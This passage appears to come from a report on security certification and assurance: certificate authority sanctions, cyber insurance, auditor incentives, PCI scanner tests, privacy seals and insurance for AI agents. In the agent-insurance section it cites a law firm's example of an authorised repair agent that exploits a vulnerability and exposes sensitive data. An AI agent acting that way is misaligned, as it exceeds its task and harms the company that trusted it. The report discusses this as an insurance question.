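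The certificates are free and originally lasted 90 days, at a time when many commercial ones lasted for years. Renewing them by hand every three months would have been tedious for a company with hundreds of websites, but a program can do it easily. Automated renewal made it realistic to shorten the maximum lifetime of all certificates.

| Web certificates issued from | Longest permitted lifetime |
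|---|---|
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes require an authority to confirm more often that the applicant still controls the domain, and they limit the harm from a certificate that nobody revokes. They also make it easier to remove a bad authority, because a browser maker can refuse its new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire. In the discussion of Entrust's report, participants complained that the company charged customers extra for automated renewal, which would have reduced its revocation problem.

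### Why the sanction worked

A certificate authority that the main browsers reject has almost nothing to sell to public websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt, Symantec sold its certificate business, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo, in 2025. Heartland, by contrast, kept processing card payments after its breach.

Publicity mattered too, and neither publicity nor the sanction was enough alone. Browser makers could have removed DigiNotar in July 2011, but they didn't know about the breach. Symantec's bad audit findings and Entrust's 2020 promises were public long before anyone imposed a penalty.

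Browser makers also had less to lose from excluding a company than the Pentagon and the card networks did, and this third condition probably mattered as much as the other two. A website can usually buy a certificate from another authority within days, and a browser maker does not depend on fees from the authorities it removes. The Pentagon and the card networks needed the companies they threatened to exclude. Even so, browser makers moved much more slowly against Symantec, which had many customers, than against DigiNotar, although the active attacks on DigiNotar's users also gave browser makers more reason to hurry in that case.

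The regime works best on faults that outsiders can see. Anyone can search the logs for a missing link or the word "test", but the logs cannot show whether an employee telephoned an applicant or whether an intruder is inside the authority's network. There is also no good count of fraudulent certificates from before and after the logs were introduced, and a rise in incident reports may only mean that more people are looking. The cases do show that authorities lost their business for breaking the rules, and most of the schemes in earlier sections lack such evidence. Researchers could not search the records of a purchasing agent whose orders are confidential, so they could check it only if its supplier published other evidence.

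### Too much power for browser makers

A reader named Ken Dawber objected in a comment on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner". He wanted outsiders to hear the case, and pointed out that websites with legitimate DigiNotar certificates would suffer for the company's failure. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

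That reply was reasonable for Firefox in 2011, but it is much weaker for Chrome, which now accounts for about two-thirds of web use. The operator of a website cannot ask most visitors to change browsers. Browser makers can also overrule the industry's vote on the rules. In 2019 certificate authorities in the CA/Browser Forum defeated a proposal to limit web certificates to 398 days. Apple then announced that its software would reject longer ones from September 2020, and the authorities had to comply.

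Google also has a stake in these decisions, since it runs a certificate authority that competes with the ones it judges. When Google dropped Symantec from Chrome, it exempted a few authorities that worked under Symantec's signature but were run and audited separately. By April 2017, Google and Apple were the only customers left in Symantec's program for such authorities. The separate operation and auditing made the exemption defensible, but the decision affected Google's own business.

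This power has some limits. Google, Apple and Mozilla decide separately, and much of the evidence is public, so a weak case would attract criticism. *Mozilla Entrust issues*, by a critic of Entrust, argued before the decision that the company's record was not yet as bad as those of previously removed authorities, and that milder measures were available. Google removed Entrust anyway, and the browser programs have no independent body to hear an appeal.

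## Liability law and insurance as reasons to comply

The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that NIST first published in 2014. A company that ignores it may have a harder time defending itself in court after a breach and may pay more for insurance, even though no browser maker or card network can punish the company for ignoring it.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable. California has so far preferred disclosure to liability. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the state's 2025 AI law requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, whereas an earlier, vetoed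 bill would have assigned liability.

### Standards in court and in statute

If the supplier of the purchasing agent leaks its customers' payment details and the customers sue for negligence, they have to show that the supplier failed to take reasonable care. American courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, and they can use a published standard to identify which precautions to consider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American courts usually turn to NIST's framework and rarely to ISO 27001, apparently because they prefer free documents, especially those from a government body. A certificate almost never settles the case, but the records supporting it can help the supplier show what precautions it took.

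Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against data breach lawsuits if it wrote, maintained and followed a security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Choi (2025) notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the first three of the six frameworks the law lists are NIST documents. The business doesn't need a certificate, so the two sides may end up arguing after a breach about whether its program conformed.

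Other states have written PCI DSS into statute. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with it. Washington protects a business from banks' claims for the cost of replacing cards if an assessor validated its compliance within the year before the breach. Nobody can revoke the assessment for this purpose afterwards, which avoids the kind of argument that followed Heartland's breach. This protection also gives the business less reason to stay compliant between assessments.

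### Choi's case against NIST's frameworks

Choi thinks courts can't use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to tell careful companies from careless ones, as legislators want them to. Under the framework, a company compares its security with a target it sets itself. One item advises companies to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The detailed controls behind that item let each company choose what it monitors, how often it checks and how quickly it makes repairs. A company that allows itself a week for repairs and one that allows itself a year can both claim to follow the framework. A law like Ohio's may therefore reward companies for documenting what they already do.

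The usual defense of a loose framework is that a small shop and a power company need different security, and that fixed rules could hold back new technology. A loose framework may also attract companies that would later accept stricter rules. Choi answers that NIST has studied software standards for more than half a century but has not added objective measures when revising the framework.

NIST tried to be stricter. After Congress gave it responsibility for federal computing standards in 1965, NIST took about three years to write each one. It invested heavily in standards for the programming language COBOL, but programmers moved to newer languages such as C. It has since withdrawn nearly all of its federal computing standards outside cryptography.

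This history partly supports the case for flexibility. Choi attributes the failures mainly to experts' disagreement about how to build good software, and concludes that there may be no single standard of reasonable care. If so, a stricter framework would have been somewhat arbitrary. NIST did much better with encryption, where a laboratory can check that a single component behaves as specified. A court could probably use a similar standard for the purchasing agent's spending limit, but not for whether the agent buys sensibly.

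### What insurers did for electrical safety

An insurer can require security controls before anything goes wrong. The applicant describes its security, and the insurer may require changes before it sets a premium. After a loss, the insurer pays or disputes the claim and can use what it learns to revise its requirements for the next year.

Insurance worked well as a reason to comply with safety standards for electrical equipment. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to research the new fire hazards of electricity, write standards and test products. Insurers and retailers came to commonly check for its mark when deciding whether to cover or stock a product. Later, electrical codes required some products to have approval from Underwriters Laboratories or a similar body. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also formed, drafted those codes.

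One example is a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. Underwriters Laboratories investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. According to Trout and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other changes in buildings and appliances could explain part of that fall.

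The insurers had some advantages, because a switch stays much the same after it leaves the factory and fires do not adapt to safety tests. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood benefits when one fire-resistant house protects the houses around it. The insurer therefore has a reason to pay for safety that individual owners would neglect.

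### The cyber insurance record

California's breach notification law of 2002 led to lawsuits from people who learned that companies had lost their data, and companies bought insurance to cover the costs. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. The department hoped insurers would spread good security the way fire insurers had spread sprinklers.

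*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance mostly did not lead companies to improve their security. Insurers relied on questionnaires, in which a company could say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) without mentioning the old accounts that lacked it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security saved the company little or nothing.

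Insurers also learned less from claims than they could have. Trout reports that lawyers provided by the insurers sometimes stopped forensic investigators from sharing findings with the policyholder, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. Malpractice insurers for American anaesthetists, by contrast, pooled confidential claims, used them to develop safer practices, and cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted those practices. Patient deaths fell about tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, though other medical advances probably helped.

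A surge in ransomware claims from 2019 led cyber insurers to raise premiums and begin refusing applicants that lacked basic controls. Trout also points out that some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form.

This pressure depends on how strongly insurers compete for customers. S&P Global describes lower prices for customers in 2026, even as claims rise in number and cost. When competition is strong, a company that dislikes one insurer's requirements can look for a more lenient insurer. A certificate authority that Chrome rejects has no comparable alternative.

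### Whether the required controls reduced losses

The insurance broker Marsh tested insurers' requirements against claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a result of 2 means that companies without the control had twice the rate of incidents.

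| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 |
| Central management of administrator rights on desktop computers | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on individual devices | 2.23 |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote login, critical data and administrator accounts | 1.44 |
| Multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts, considered alone | 0.85 |

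Most insurers had named multi-factor authentication among their top three controls, but it predicted fewer incidents only when companies used it widely. The top result, for enforcing secure settings, is less reliable than it looks because 96 per cent of companies said they did this, which leaves few for comparison. The companies also graded themselves, and the researchers analysed each control separately, so a high ratio may partly reflect other things that well-run companies do.

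Marsh McLennan's follow-up study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control in reducing cyber risk* (2025), has the same problem. It found fewer breaches at companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach. A rehearsal does little to keep an intruder out, so these companies are probably more careful in general. Reinsurance News reports a more direct result from the same research: each additional 25 per cent of computers covered by detection software was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach.

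Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) more than 20 per cent lower than the market's, and that their lead over the worst quarter widened during the ransomware surge. They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, against 250 per cent across the economy. They credit the controls and advice that came with insurance, as well as careful selection of customers. But an insurer that selects safer customers will have fewer claims even if it makes nobody safer, and these figures cannot show how much of the difference is due to selection. The lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes an agent standard called AIUC-1 and would benefit if insurers relied on such standards. Claims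 data from Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, covered later, are more direct evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer losses.

### When a discount pays for the control

Suppose a small company is deciding whether to pay for a firewall. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a median breach loss of $170,000, a frequency of about 0.015 breaches a year, and a firewall that costs $2,960 and is said to reduce losses by 80 per cent. Assume that the $2,960 is a yearly cost and that the insurer expects to pay out 60 cents of every premium dollar in claims.

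- Expected yearly loss without the firewall: 0.015 × $170,000 = $2,550.
- Expected yearly loss with it: 0.2 × $2,550 = $510.
- Premium without the firewall: $2,550 ÷ 0.6 = $4,250.
- Saving from a 25 per cent discount: about $1,060.

The company would spend $2,960 on the firewall to save $1,060 on its insurance premium. If the discount were its only reason to buy the firewall, the discount would have to be about 70 per cent. Trout and colleagues say cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security.

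The example understates the firewall's value, because a few huge breaches raise the average loss well above the median. A firewall can also prevent some losses that insurance doesn't cover. Still, a company that has rejected a control because of its cost won't adopt it for a discount that leaves the company worse off. The company has much more to lose if insurers refuse to cover it, which is probably why insurers' minimum requirements had more influence than their discounts.

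### Insurance for agents in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in older kinds of policy that did not mention agents but whose general wording happened to cover them. From January, American insurers could add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, and several wrote their own. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a news report from April that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. A blanket exclusion gives a company no insurance reason to improve its controls, because the company loses the cover however good they are.

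Cyber insurers have been more cautious. Most were clarifying their existing wording instead of adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management in August (2026). QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But an agent can cause a loss without one. Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) describes an agent that a company allows onto its network to repair vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data, but no hacker was involved and the agent's access was initially authorised. If the purchasing agent spent $19,000 on the wrong gloves, it would also be using authority that the company gave it. When an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the loss as a non-cyber event.

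Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as false outputs and poor performance. Trout and colleagues say that policies designed for AI have limits of up to $50 million and are expensive and often narrow.

Insurers have few past claims to set these prices from. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that underwriters are starting to consider how much access an agent has and what safeguards apply before it acts. For the purchasing agent, these would include the vendor list and the approval rule. Trout and colleagues propose replacing the missing claims data with tests. Ordinary trials would estimate how often an agent fails, and simulated attacks would estimate how much damage it could do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) would base prices on records of what the agent actually did.

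Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers competing for a growing market to avoid the expense of detailed testing and go back to setting premiums by a company's size and industry. Trout responds that testing a live AI system is cheap, and that even crude premiums can discourage excessive risk if they rise with the amount of AI a company uses. Insurers don't yet have enough claims to know whether good test results lead to smaller losses.

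### One model, many claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million to an agent failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 agents use the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that affects every company. The average yearly cost is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

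Real customers fall between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 per cent of the market for models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues, although many developers keep a backup provider. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warns that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price a failure that affects many customers at once.

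So far, insurers have limited this risk by capping payouts at low amounts and excluding failures at the model provider. To apply such an exclusion, they have to work out whether the model or the customer's configuration caused the loss. This is often impossible without detailed logs, so insurers have a reason to require customers to keep them.

Insurers also have a reason to require limits that work outside the model. If 1,000 companies each used a policy enforcement point to cap their purchasing agent's spending at $20,000 a month, a faulty model could make them waste at most $20 million a month on bad orders. Insurers would lose that protection if all 1,000 companies had bought the same enforcement point and it failed too.

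## How assessors are chosen, paid and checked

Insurers and customers that ask for a certificate usually rely on an assessor they did not choose. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that carry out FIPS 140 and Common Criteria evaluations. Software companies hire their own SOC 2 auditors, and certificate authorities also hire their own auditors.

The Ware task force originally wanted experts to test each computer on behalf of the agency responsible for it, as the NSA later did for the Orange Book, according to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012). FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria moved the testing to commercial laboratories. The paper accepts that there were good economic reasons for this, but the move gave vendors a reason to look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

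A government body still reviews the laboratory's report before it grants a certificate, and it can take away the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. They also report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

### Why a lenient laboratory wins business

Suppose the supplier of the purchasing agent needs a certificate to make sales that would earn it $400,000 in profit. Two accredited laboratories offer to test the agent for the same fee, but one looks much harder for problems.

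| | Strict laboratory | Lenient laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Laboratory's own costs | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Laboratory's profit if it gets the job | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Chance that the agent passes | 60% | 95% |
| Supplier's expected gain after the fee | $190,000 | $330,000 |

In this example, the supplier expects to be $140,000 better off with the lenient laboratory, without anyone paying a bribe or writing anything false. Even if the strict laboratory charged nothing, the supplier would expect to gain only $240,000, which is still less than it expects to gain with the lenient one.

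The risk of losing its accreditation might make the lenient laboratory more careful. If the accreditation is worth $1 million in future profits, leniency becomes unprofitable once each lenient job carries more than a 3.5 per cent chance of losing it ($35,000 ÷ $1 million). If laboratories never lose their accreditation, that chance is close to zero.

Some certifiers have an even stronger reason to be lenient. The laboratories in the example are paid whether or not the agent passes, but Edelman (2006) noted that companies selling trust seals to websites may earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

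When a rule requires a certificate, a strict laboratory's reputation is worth less, because customers need the certificate regardless of who issued it. Still, some suppliers want to hear about flaws before attackers find them, and some customers know which laboratories do good work.

Jeremiah Grossman's company, WhiteHat Security, was on the PCI council's list of approved scanning vendors, which probe merchants' websites for flaws over the internet. According to *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007), Grossman said that some customers had argued about how serious a flaw was because they needed to pass, and that WhiteHat sent them to a competitor it expected to pass them. He had a commercial reason to describe his rivals as lax, but he was also admitting that his own company had sent them customers.

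### Card terminals without a certificate

The terminals where shoppers enter their PINs are supposed to detect or resist any device a criminal adds to capture the number. Murdoch and colleagues report that many terminals on the market failed to do this. One was the Ingenico i3300, which sellers advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on it before the researchers published their findings.

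The researchers tried to find out how the terminal had passed, but they could not learn which laboratory had tested it, and their request for the report was refused. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certification body had taken part. APACS, the British banking association that ran the scheme, called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified". Some vendors called them certified anyway, and the British agency responsible for the Common Criteria appeared uninterested in stopping them.

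The scheme had dropped the government review, and secrecy made the laboratory less likely to lose its licence, since nobody can complain about a laboratory without knowing its name. Secrecy also hurt cardholders. When a customer disputes a payment, the bank may cite the terminal's certification as evidence that the customer was careless or dishonest, often without disclosing the report. The customer's own expert then cannot check what the laboratory left out.

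A stricter laboratory would not have solved every problem the researchers describe, because a flaw can lie outside the scope of the evaluation. IBM's 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, earned the highest FIPS 140 level for its hardware and core software. But the evaluation did not cover the program that enforced the banks' rules about who could extract keys, and in 2001 researchers found a way around those rules.

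### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the assessors. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and PCI rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 before getting a certificate. They ordered scans from six companies. After each scan they fixed only what the company demanded, then ordered another scan, to find out how many flaws the shop could keep and still pass.

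| Scanner | Price | Approved by the PCI council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, and five broke the council's scanning guidelines. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's system and gave the same results for a sixth of the price.

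Some of these failures probably had little to do with incentives. None of the six companies found the two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through its login pages, but such flaws are hard to detect from outside. Only one of the four general-purpose web scanners that the researchers also tried found either flaw. All six companies did notice that the database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, yet only two insisted on a fix. The other four passed the shop anyway, as a lenient laboratory would. The researchers could not establish why, and they could afford to test only a few companies.

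The researchers also ran 17 lighter tests on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This figure is less certain than the results from the test shop, for two reasons. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one. Also, 63 per cent of the sites lacked the same safeguard, a check that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not changed.

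Even a perfect scanner would cover only a small part of PCI DSS. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify 31 of the 340 answers in the longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants.

When shown these results, the PCI council said that it routinely warns scanning companies or removes them from its list after customer feedback, and that it keeps changing the test sites it uses to approve scanners so that they cannot learn the answers. Changing the test sites is a good idea, but customer feedback is less useful for finding lenient scanners because a merchant that passed easily has no reason to complain.

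### The websites that bought a privacy seal

A lenient certifier may also attract the applicants who most need a certificate to look respectable, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looked for it among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated system visited websites, signed up with new email addresses, installed the programs on offer and recorded any junk mail or spyware that resulted. Among roughly half a million of the most visited sites, 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it.

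A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal and about 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones did. A visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

The seal may have survived because visitors were not fully informed. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy sites, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation and that later ones took advantage of it. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate.

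TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first released them, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sides could be right, because a site could rewrite its privacy policy to satisfy TRUSTe and still send hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. Edelman judged sites by what visitors probably thought the seal meant, and did not test whether TRUSTe applied its own rules. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

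A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 sites in the comparison were untrustworthy, though with so few cases the result could be luck. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed its privacy program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

### The allegations against Delve

Many young companies now use software to collect evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells such software, of fabricating compliance evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, treats the claims as unproven. It warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied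 on them may face lawsuits and action from regulators.

Delve disputes the accusations. *The Delve Scandal*, in Inc. magazine's newsletter 1 Smart Business Story, reports that Delve attributed similarities between its customers' reports to the industry's use of standard templates. Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve later blamed a "malicious attack" and complained of cherry-picked screenshots. Delve also said it was removing some audit firms from its network.

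Whether or not the allegations are true, an auditor risks more by giving a customer a bad report when a compliance company referred that customer, because the company may stop referring customers to it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this evidence can separate the effect of who pays the assessor from the effects of other differences between strict and lenient assessors. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to doing so.

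Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

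Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. A random half kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
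- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also repeated some measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

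The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them. This is good evidence that the old incentives, not just a few dishonest firms, produced the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

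Some false reporting continued under the new system. 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent of the repeat measurements. The trial tested the system's four parts together, so it does not show the effect of each one, although the researchers found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

They argue that the parts depend on one another, as the example of the two laboratories shows. If a scheme assigns the purchasing agent to a laboratory at random, a laboratory can no longer win the job by being lenient. But a lenient laboratory still saves $20,000 by doing less work, so someone has to check what it did.

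### Repeating a security test

The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. An assessor could similarly check the purchasing agent's spending limit by resending another laboratory's trial orders to the same version of the policy enforcement point. If that laboratory had reported no wrongly approved orders and the assessor found 300, the laboratory would need to explain the difference.

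A laboratory that spent three weeks looking for any way past the controls is much harder to check. Two honest teams may find different flaws, as the tiger teams of the 1970s did, so a missed flaw does not prove anyone was careless. A scheme could instead plant known flaws in a test product, as Rahaman and colleagues did, and count how many each laboratory finds. This works only while the laboratories cannot recognise the test product. The supplier would also have to keep a copy of the exact version the first laboratory examined.

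The drop in pollution may be harder to reproduce than the drop in false reports. Gujarat's factories were responding to a regulator that could shut them down. A more accurate SOC 2 report would go only to customers, who may not read it closely enough to make the supplier fix anything.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Removes the reward for pleasing the supplier | An assessor may lack the right skills or have to learn an unfamiliar product |
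| Pooled fees | Stop suppliers from tying payment to the result | Someone must collect the money and set a price without competition |
| Repeat tests | Catch assessors who skip work or hide results | A second assessor's time, and access to the same version |
| Published reports | Let customers and researchers find weak assessments | Suppliers reveal weaknesses, and assessors may write more vaguely |
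| Assessor liability | Makes a careless pass expensive | Higher fees, legal disputes and fewer willing assessors |
| Withdrawal of accreditation | Puts all of an assessor's future business at risk | Longer queues, and doubt about certificates it already issued |

Repeat tests look like good value where the test is easy to reproduce. In the laboratory example, if a repeat costs $35,000 and the scheme repeats one evaluation in five, the average cost is $7,000 per evaluation, or 14 per cent of the fee. If the repeat always exposed a lenient laboratory, the scheme would have to withdraw accreditation in about 18 per cent of the cases exposed to make leniency unprofitable, even if suppliers could still choose their laboratory.

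Pooled fees would probably meet more resistance. The fee in Gujarat was almost twice what factories had been paying, and the researchers had raised the money themselves. A permanent scheme would have to charge suppliers, who would no longer control the price or choose their assessor.

Publishing reports is cheaper, and the Common Criteria and FIPS 140 already require it. Murdoch and colleagues think publication matters most when people other than the system's owner depend on the result, as cardholders do. A public report on the purchasing agent could list which controls the laboratory tested and how many trial orders it sent, without giving details that would help an attacker.

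Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligently approving sites they should have rejected. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all. Edelman acknowledged that similar claims against credit rating agencies and financial auditors had mixed results. Liability would be especially hard to apply to AI agents, because a court would have to decide what a competent assessor should have found in a field with few settled methods.

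A scheme can easily threaten to withdraw an assessor's accreditation, but doing so can cause serious problems. Removing one of NIAP's nine laboratories would lengthen the wait at the others. Where countries accept one another's certificates, a strict country may also have to accept the work of lenient laboratories abroad. Kaluvuri and colleagues noted that the Common Criteria recognition agreement did not provide for any monitoring or auditing to keep laboratories in different countries consistent. A new scheme has the fewest assessors in its first years, so whoever approves auditors for an agent standard such as AIUC-1 will find it hardest to remove one during that period, when the other auditors are learning whether the scheme will carry out its threat.

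## Whether certified products and organisations were more secure

Even if assessors were honest and certified firms had fewer breaches than uncertified ones, certification might not be the reason. Firms that already have good security find an assessment easier to pass, so they are more likely to apply for one. This selection bias affects nearly every study of whether certification works.

### How a useless certificate can look effective

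In a hypothetical example, careful firms suffer breaches at a rate of 2 per cent a year and careless firms at 6 per cent, and a certificate changes neither rate. Eighty per cent of certified firms are careful, compared with 30 per cent of uncertified firms.

- Certified firms: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8% a year.
- Uncertified firms: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.8% a year.

A researcher comparing the two groups would find about 42 per cent fewer breaches among the certified firms and could easily attribute the difference to the certificate.

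Other differences can make certified firms look less secure than they are. A firm can report only the breaches it notices, and many standards require the logs and monitoring that help it notice them. A certified purchasing agent with a complete log would probably have more known bad orders than one with no log, even if both made the same mistakes. Certified firms may also be larger or hold government data, which makes them more attractive to attackers.

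The table adds these two effects to the example in turn. The first assumption is that certified firms notice 90 per cent of their breaches and uncertified firms 50 per cent. The second is that extra attention from attackers doubles the breach rate of certified firms.

| Differences between the groups | Recorded rate, certified | Recorded rate, uncertified | Apparent effect of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
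| More of the certified firms are careful | 2.8% | 4.8% | Cuts breaches by 42% |
| Certified firms also notice more breaches | 2.5% | 2.4% | Almost none |
| Attackers also prefer certified firms | 5.0% | 2.4% | Doubles breaches |

The certificate is equally useless in all three rows.

Another problem is that many firms improve their security only after an attack, so a study that looks at each firm only once may find more attacks among firms with more security measures. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* follows medium-sized and large organisations over several years. According to ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*, organisations in the survey that had suffered an incident were more likely to make improvements afterwards, while the others made few changes on their own initiative.

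Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used a compulsory survey of Israeli businesses to study 993 firms that knew about a 2017 government security directive. Firms with more security measures were more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year.

To get around the timing problem, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which here meant something that had led some firms to adopt measures before those attacks. They used whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directive, and the result reversed. For large firms that sold online and used cloud services, having all six basic measures, such as up-to-date software and two-factor login, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

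This method is better than a plain comparison, but it works only if the directive affected attacks solely through the measures the researchers counted. Before any adjustment, firms that had fully implemented the directive had about one more measure than the rest (15.8 out of 20, against 14.7) and an incident rate 7 percentage points lower. One extra measure seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in incident rates. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and vigilant firms probably protect themselves in ways the survey didn't list. The study also tested the effect of security measures whether or not anyone had certified them.

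### Known flaws in Common Criteria products

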